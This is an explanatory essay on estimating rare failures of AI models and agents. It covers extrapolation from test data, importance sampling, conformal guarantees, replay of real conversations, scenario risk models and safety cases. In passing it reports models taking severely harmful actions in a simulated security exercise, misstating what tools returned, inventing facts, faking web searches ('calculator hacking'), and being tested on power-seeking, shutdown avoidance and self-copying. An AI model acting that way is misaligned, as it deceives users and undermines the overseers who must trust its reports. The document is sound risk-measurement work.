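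All of this evidence is about one version of the agent. When the company installs a new model, the old record no longer bounds the agent's failure rate, because the new model can fail in ways the old one never did. Levy and Perl would require a new test after any material update. The same problem applies to Waymo's 271 million miles. The Insurance Institute's data go back to 2021, and Waymo is now introducing the sixth generation of its driving system, so part of that total comes from software the cars no longer use.

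The old version's record still has some value in forming a prior belief about the new one. If version 5 differs from version 4 only in a small correction, it will probably be about as reliable. The company can check that assumption against its earlier updates. Suppose one of the last 20 introduced a serious fault. The best estimate of the chance that the next update will introduce one is then 5%, but the upper confidence bound is about 22%, so the company can hardly claim to be much more than 80% confident that the new version is as good as the old. Even if the old version's true failure rate was only 1 in 100 million, the conservative calculation would then require another 17 million clean tasks before the company could be 95% confident of meeting the target of 1 in 10 million.

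Newer models are not reliably safer either. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, the share of runs with a severely harmful action was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. That version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake.

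## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A test set for a language model usually contains a few hundred to a few thousand queries, while people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and that rate would mean a million failures in every billion queries. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed, and to extrapolate from the results. To estimate lower failure rates than counting failures allows, each method adds an assumption that the test data usually can't confirm.

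### How close each query comes to failing

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query safely 999 times and harmfully once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a query produces the harmful output. A test that samples one answer per query will nearly always record a pass whether this probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, but measuring the probability distinguishes the two cases.

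Testing only one answer per request can miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6% in the first test but 64% in the second, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the two models.

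### Extrapolating to the worst queries

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest one among many more queries. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extrapolating it can never produce a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow the Gumbel shape. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then at high scores its logarithm falls along a straight line:

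ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n. Solving for that score and converting it back gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Since a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the customer-service company measures the probability of a wrongful deletion for 1,000 deletion requests. It finds that one request in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

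| Deletion requests | Probability of wrongful deletion for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (one month) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (ten months) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (about eight years) | 1 in 15 |

Averaged over all requests, this curve implies about one wrongful deletion every six years, a forecast the company made without seeing any failures.

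Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a Claude model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making it. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, because a single pass through the network is enough to compute that probability. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For the chance of at least one bad output, they extended the range to 500,000 by reusing queries.

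Their baseline fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which lets ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail. The table converts their average errors, which they report as powers of ten, into factors:

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Wrong by a factor of 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
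| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

The Gumbel method is clearly better than the baseline, but a factor of 50 is still a large error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

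They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions from a developer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

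These experiments suit extrapolation well because all the queries about one substance came from the same process, and Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same pool. They did not study what happens when the queries change. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that means extending the line on the graph only slightly, but nobody has checked a forecast that far out.

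### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, measuring its probability takes tens of thousands of samples for a single query. Importance sampling reduces this by drawing answers from a different model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make such a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to the original model's internal activations (the values its neurons produce), which shifts it towards harmful answers. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

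(1/k) × the sum of h(x<sub>i</sub>) × p(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

A harmful answer that the altered model is 100 times as likely to give as the original therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also works only if the altered model tends to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a failure that the altered model rarely produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample will not show the error.

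Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For the model Phi-4, one rewording of a request for ways to demean someone raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic, and a company needs estimates for many wordings. It can use these to estimate the chance that at least one of n new queries has an elicitation probability above τ, which is 1 − F(τ)<sup>n</sup>, where F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ. Forecasts from 30% of the rewordings matched the other 70% well. But the split was random, so most of the queries in the 70% were probably rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%.

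In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe model instead. They blend the outputs of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. As the blend approaches the original model, the logarithm of the harmful-answer rate falls roughly in a straight line, so they measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. That result concerns how well the method ranks prompts, and a method can rank prompts well but still get their rates wrong. Pernice and Aranguri also warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

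Much of this work builds on research that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published in 2024. They studied the simpler problem of estimating how often a model that always gives its most probable next word fragment will produce one particular fragment when the input is random. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run them on about 4 billion inputs and get close approximations of the true probabilities, down to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling, which here searched for inputs that produced the fragment, performed better than extrapolation from activations. The extrapolation method split each activation into a part that favoured the fragment and a remainder, then recombined parts from different inputs. This turned a thousand inputs into a million combinations, but it assumed that the two parts were independent.

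That ranking does not hold in every setting. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the 2024 scoring adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest fragments and returned zero. Extrapolation from activations never returned zero but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

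Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If a tenth of simulated activations get close to producing the fragment, a tenth of those get closer, and so on for six steps, the probability is one in a million. At each step, the program copies the successful activations and varies them slightly. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. A regulator who cares mainly about missed dangers might prefer the older method.

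None of these methods is close to measuring an agent's failures over a long task. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) also guides its search towards the rare event in stages. In one comparison, its estimates ranged from 5 to 13 in 100,000, depending partly on which layer of the network guided the search.

### A cut-off with a statistical guarantee

The methods so far estimate how often a system fails. Conformal risk control instead adjusts the system until its expected loss is below a chosen limit. It needs a set of past cases with known outcomes, called calibration data, and a setting that makes the system more cautious. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to AI summaries of medical documents, states the standard rule. If the loss in each case lies between 0 and 1, and α is the limit, choose a setting for which

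(L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub> + … + L<sub>n</sub> + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 to the numerator amounts to assuming the worst possible loss on the next case. The expected loss on that case is then at most α, provided the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for limiting the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, instead of the overall average loss. The model generates several answers to each calibration prompt, and both people and an automated scoring program rate how harmful each answer is. For any cut-off on the program's score, the method discards the answers above it and records the worst human rating among those left for each prompt. It then estimates the expected shortfall of these ratings and adds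 a margin for sampling error. The method chooses the highest cut-off for which this total stays within the limit both at that cut-off and at every lower one. In use, the model gives only answers that score below the chosen cut-off, and declines to respond if there are none.

With enough calibration prompts, the expected shortfall of the human ratings will be within the limit at the chosen confidence, for example 95%. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scoring program is, because a poor one leads to a stricter cut-off and more refusals. The customer-service company could use the same approach to decide which deletions its agent should pass to a clerk. But the guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), which controls the same measure in a different way, also requires exchangeable cases.

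The size of the calibration sample restricts how low a limit conformal methods can certify. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left side of the rule above is 1/(n + 1), so 1,000 cases can never certify a limit below 1 in 1,001. The company tolerates one event involving 10,000 or more records in five years, and it receives about 600,000 deletion requests in that time. Certifying that limit would take about five years of traffic, or 600,000 rated requests, without such an event.

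Quantiles have the same problem. Suppose the company wants to limit the loss in the worst 1 in 10,000 cases and has 1,000 calibration cases. The chance that none of them belongs to that worst group is

0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 90%

The data would then contain no information about how bad those cases are. Chen and colleagues' formula for expected shortfall is misleading here because its estimate becomes the largest loss in the sample and its margin of error becomes zero, so the result looks most certain when there is no data to support it. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which assumes a sample large enough for the chosen level. A company should still check that its sample contains at least a few dozen cases from the part of the tail it wants to control.

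### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Developers can avoid some of this extrapolation by testing on real traffic. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with the previous one, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. The share of bad answers is a forecast of the rate after release, which the company can then check. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

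For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the results. Here are six of the 20, chosen to include good and bad forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
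| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Many of the forecasts were close, and the replay correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple. But its forecast for the fake searches, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was off by a factor of 21. Five of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer that used these forecasts to show it meets a limit would therefore need a wide safety margin.

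The replay was also no better on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on the behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. This is arguably the more important test, since a developer mainly wants to know what a new model will do differently.

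Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the real product. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The models were no more likely to recognise a replay as a test than to mistake a real conversation for one. A detector classified about 5% of both replayed and real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

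Reproducing the environment is harder for an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools of OpenAI's coding agent, then had a judge try to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, the judge chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had aids such as a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. Similarly, when the customer-service company replays old messages, its copy of the database should show the records as they stood when each message arrived.

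Replay can still miss very rare failures. As Williams and colleagues note, a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance that it will appear is about 10%. Replay is more informative about ordinary wrongful deletions, because the company can replay all of last year's 120,000 deletion requests. If the new version would wrongly delete about one record a month, it should do so about 12 times in the replay.

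### A cause of failure that the sample lacks

Engineers can use a century of river levels to estimate the worst flood in 500 years if rain causes all the floods. They can't use those levels to estimate the flood that would follow the collapse of a dam upstream, because no flood in the record had that cause. A curve fitted to the rainfall floods will fit just as well whether the dam is sound or cracked.

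Suppose the customer-service company has bought a smaller firm and imported its records, which use an older format. In these records, the field where the agent expects a customer's number contains the number of a group of about 12,000 customers. When someone from the smaller firm asks to delete an account, the agent deletes the whole group. One deletion request in 20,000 involves such a record.

A test of 1,000 requests has about a 95% chance of containing none of them. The company would then see only the ordinary misunderstandings from the earlier example, fit its curve to those and forecast one wrongful deletion in six years. In fact, this bug alone would cause an average of six a year, each deleting more than the 10,000 records that the company tolerates losing once in five years. Running the agent a million times on each of the same 1,000 requests would make the curve more precise but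 would not improve the forecast. A less careful version of the agent, used for importance sampling, would misread more messages but would still receive none in the old format.

The conformal guarantee would still hold but would be too weak to help, because 1,000 cases can certify a failure rate no lower than 1 in 1,001, and the bug is much rarer than that. A replay of last year's requests would contain about six of the dangerous ones if the old records were already in use, but none if the company imported those records last week. If the engineers replayed the requests against a simplified database that held only the new format, the agent would pass every time.

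A new model can also introduce new causes of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no curve fitted to the previous model's failures would have predicted it. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, but the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they calculated that their review of about 700,000 conversations after release could reliably find only new behaviours that occur more than about 3 times in 100,000.

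The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that calculate the probability of a failure from the network itself, without needing to find an input that causes one. Such a method might detect a trigger that no test contained. This is a reasonable goal, but the results so far are for much simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the center, presents a method that is more efficient than sampling on simple, untrained networks with random weights. Even a perfect analysis of the agent's network would need a description of the inputs it will receive, and here the unexpected part of those inputs is in the database.

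Extrapolation is therefore most useful for failures with a known and gradual cause, such as ambiguous wording, where many requests nearly cause a failure and a few do cause one. The company can find the format bug much more easily by listing every record format in its database and testing the agent on each. It can also have the database software reject any command from the agent that would delete more than 100 records. That rule would prevent the loss of a whole group in one command, whatever made the agent issue it.

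## Estimating catastrophic risk from scenarios and expert judgement

The customer-service company has never lost its whole customer database, and no realistic amount of testing would show how often its agent might destroy the database. Engineers estimate such risks by listing the ways the disaster could happen and splitting each one into steps, which are often common enough to measure, or at least familiar enough for an expert to judge. They multiply the probabilities of the steps to get the risk from each scenario, then add those risks to get the total.

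### Three safeguards and a shared fault

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard ways to lay out the steps in a scenario. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches forward depending on whether each safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose the agent orders the deletion of every record. A database rule should reject the command because it covers more than 100 records. If the rule fails, an alarm should alert an engineer who stops the deletion, and if that fails too, the company should be able to restore the data from a backup. Each of these safeguards fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

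1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now suppose the company manages all three through one administrator account, and one time in a hundred a fault in that account disables them together. The rest of the time, each fails independently one time in eleven, so each still fails one time in ten overall. The chance that all three fail is now

1/100 + 99/100 × (1/11)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 1/93

Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference, because every row of this table has the same individual failure rate:

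| How often a shared fault disables all three | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 510 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 in 93 |
| 1 time in 20 | 1 in 20 |

An analyst should therefore estimate the probability that each step fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. With the 1-in-100 fault, the rule fails 10% of the time, the alarm fails in 18% of those cases, and the backup fails 59% of the time when both have failed. Chemical engineers often avoid the problem by counting only safeguards that are testable and independent of the others.

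The shared fault is more likely in some scenarios than in others, which affects the total. These figures are invented:

| Why the agent orders the deletion | How often | Chance that all safeguards fail | Database lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads a request | Once in 2 years | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 2,000 years |
| An attacker tricks it | Once in 5 years | 1 in 93 | Once in 465 years |
| A faulty update affects the agent and the safeguards | Once in 10 years | 1 in 20 | Once in 200 years |

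Adding the three rates gives about one loss every 130 years. An analyst who assumed independence throughout would have calculated one every 1,250 years. About two-thirds of the risk comes from the faulty update, although it is the least common of the three causes. The total covers only the listed scenarios, so it is a lower bound unless the company adds Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" causes.

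### What happened with reactors and the Space Shuttle

The first large study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen completed for the NRC in 1975. Regulators had previously argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, experts recognised in 1966 that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was improbable, so they needed to estimate its probability.

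Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. Their summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the uncertainty in them was "greatly understated". The reviewers criticised the data, the statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, but considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

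Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. American commercial reactors had operated for only a few hundred reactor-years. If the figure was 400, Rasmussen's estimate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt by then. One accident can't refute such an estimate, but it does support Lewis's view that the uncertainty was wider than the study reported. The study seems to have been more reliable about which accidents mattered most than about how often they would happen. It found that the main contributors to risk were seemingly minor events, not the catastrophic failures that regulators had focused on, and Three Mile Island began with a small fault that the operators misunderstood.

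NASA largely abandoned numerical risk estimates after a 1960s analysis for the Apollo programme put the chance of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them home at under 5%. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded.

NASA managers' estimate of the Space Shuttle's risk erred in the opposite direction. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA what they had thought the chance was of losing the vehicle on a flight. Working engineers told him roughly 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. Even before the accident, there was evidence against that figure, because a safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24.

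*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss by then was about 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers'. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights. It later applied its mature risk model to the whole programme and estimated a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Even the engineers may have underestimated the early risk by a factor of ten. The retrospective estimate is also uncertain, because at a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only about 8%.

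### Scenario models for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) modifies the reactor method for systems whose failures are harder to list. Assessors work through a catalogue of what the AI system can do, what it knows, which tools it can reach and which parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from well-known accidents. They consider harm from competence, such as an attacker controlling an agent that writes excellent database commands, and from incompetence, such as an agent writing poor commands with no attacker involved. They trace each path forward from the system and backward from the harm, then place the risk in a band instead of giving a single probability. The method is probably most useful for finding scenarios, since the bands still depend on the assessors' judgement.

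Other researchers have tried to calculate the damage that criminals could do with AI. A benchmark, or standard test, can measure whether a model solves hacking puzzles, but not how much money its users will steal. To link test results to losses, researchers use expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates. Typically the experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again.

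In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would affect one step of a cyberattack. They showed the experts five puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked, for each, how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

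Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded answers from two participants who had misread a question. The experts worked in two groups with identical materials. For the fourth puzzle, final answers ranged from 55% to 60% in one group, while both remaining members of the other answered 33%. The first group thought solving such puzzles would help criminals who lacked technical skill. The second thought real malware involves many connected problems that no isolated puzzle captures.

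Agreement within the group is weak evidence that its answer is right, because the members had heard each other's reasons. One expert moved from 40% to 55% after the discussion of the fourth puzzle, and another dropped from 75% to 30% on the first. Some of the disagreement came from the question itself, as participants wanted to know how good the victim's defences were and how long the criminals had. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, recommends writing down such assumptions, including the attackers' skills, tools and resources.

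A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. In each, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Estimating a single scenario, ransomware against a small company, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, language models standing in for experts supplied the AI-related estimates, and one human expert checked those estimates for implausible values.

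For the ransomware scenario, the researchers could compare language models' estimates with those of human experts. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the experts' figure for how much AI increased the total damage was sometimes more than ten times the models'. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of it. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

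The researchers also warn that the models handle tail risk poorly. Experts estimated the average damage and their uncertainty about it, but few people can judge intuitively how much a very rare, very large attack adds to an average. The researchers would prefer to model such attacks separately.

Most of these models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the AI's unknown skill makes the chance of success at each either 30% or 70%, with equal probability. The average chance per step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives about a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if the same skill determines all five steps, the chance is 8.5%. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing all the values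 in each simulation from one expert, so an optimist's estimates are used together.

In a discussion below SaferAI's post, one commenter doubted that splitting the risk into steps helps. The commenter argued that if an attack became very profitable, more criminals would try it and victims would improve their defences. Multiplying fixed numbers leaves this out, whereas an expert who estimates the total damage directly can allow for it. The commenter also argued that if experts agree on each step but not on the total, the model hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who estimate a total may be imagining different attacks without realising it. It hopes to use both approaches and compare them.

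Halstead and Righetti (2026) used a scenario and expert judgement to estimate risk in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. In each survey round, they asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful attack code such worms need, and that anyone could use the AI without safeguards.

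Their model multiplies capability, willingness and damage. It implies that the first major worm would cause roughly $1 billion to $10 billion more expected damage a year with the AI advance than without it. Within each group, the 90% ranges for expected damage spanned a factor of ten to a hundred. When asked directly, the median expert put the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41% assuming the advance, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median forecaster put it at 15%, about three times the figure without the advance.

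The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but not on which attackers would cause it, so agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about the steps. Using both methods exposed an inconsistency in the direct answers that neither method would have shown alone. The respondents' baseline chance of a $10 billion worm fitted the historical record, but their estimates of total yearly damage were about ten times too high to fit it, and Halstead and Righetti found those estimates implausible.

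Nobody has yet checked any of these AI risk models against later events, and testing them on the worst scenarios would require a catastrophe to happen. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, recommend building several models with different assumptions. If two models disagree about the yearly damage but rank the same safeguard first, a developer can still use the ranking, which is consistent with the reactor study's record.

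### How a safety case organises the evidence and the doubts

A safety case should explain why a developer believes its probability estimates, which a list of the estimates does not do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the cyber study, describes risk models and safety cases as complementary, because a risk model models the causes of harm and a safety case sets out the argument for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

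The company's main claim might be that its agent will destroy the database less than once in 100 years. This would depend on several smaller claims: that the list of scenarios is nearly complete, that the agent orders a mass deletion about as often as the company assumes, and that the safeguards rarely fail together. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template that supports the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no such explanation.

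A good safety case also includes specific doubts that could undermine its claims, which engineers call "defeaters". Suppose a reviewer notes that all three safeguards depend on one administrator account. The company could give each safeguard its own account, or disable the shared account in a test and check whether the backup still works. Otherwise it should treat the doubt as unresolved and use the higher failure rate. A hazard log can record who must deal with each danger.

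Writing doubts down doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them, a problem engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry later found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

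Feakins and colleagues fear that the same could happen to AI safety cases. Most are written once a model exists and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous, with little about how its developers made it safe. They point out that aircraft are safe because of thousands of earlier design decisions, not just because they don't crash in tests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. His objection is strongest when a company has already decided to release the model. A safety case is more useful if its reviewers have a real chance of stopping the release.

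### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, and a reviewer is 99% sure of each. If the claims are independent, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters so much for tiny risks. An analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

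P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Take an argument that puts a risk at 1 in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. Refining the analysis until it gave 1 in a billion would therefore hardly change the total. Reducing it substantially would require a more reliable argument or a lower risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong.

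Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The underlying theory can also be wrong, or the model can leave out something important, like the shared administrator account.

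Ord and colleagues agree that for ordinary risks, an error may be as likely to make the estimate too high as too low. But when an estimate is close to zero, the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. The correction hardly matters for a risk of 10%, so it would barely change the company's estimate of one loss in 130 years. It matters enormously for extremely small estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, which is smaller than the chance of an error in any human argument.

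A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only once in 10,000 times, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 500,000. But arguments, like safeguards, can share a fault, so two teams that rely on the same benchmark haven't produced independent arguments. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same mistake invalidates both arguments, the total risk is about 1 in 85,000.

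The weak point in the calculation is the assumed risk if the argument is wrong, because the total can depend heavily on it and there is rarely good evidence for any particular figure. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the first total would be 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unjustified than for finding the right one.

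### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can price car insurance using records of past accidents, and an astronomer can predict an asteroid's path from the theory of gravity. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no record of similar events and no reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a better justification than that before it restricts what people may do.

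Nobody can tell whether forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions are also good at estimating the chance of very rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 100 independent catastrophes and the forecasts were right, there would still be a 37% chance that none happened. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 such questions without a catastrophe to reject the 1% figure. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median among successful forecasters was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

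Kapoor and Narayanan kept this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject using such probabilities to weigh costs and benefits, and prefer policies that would help across many futures, such as making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

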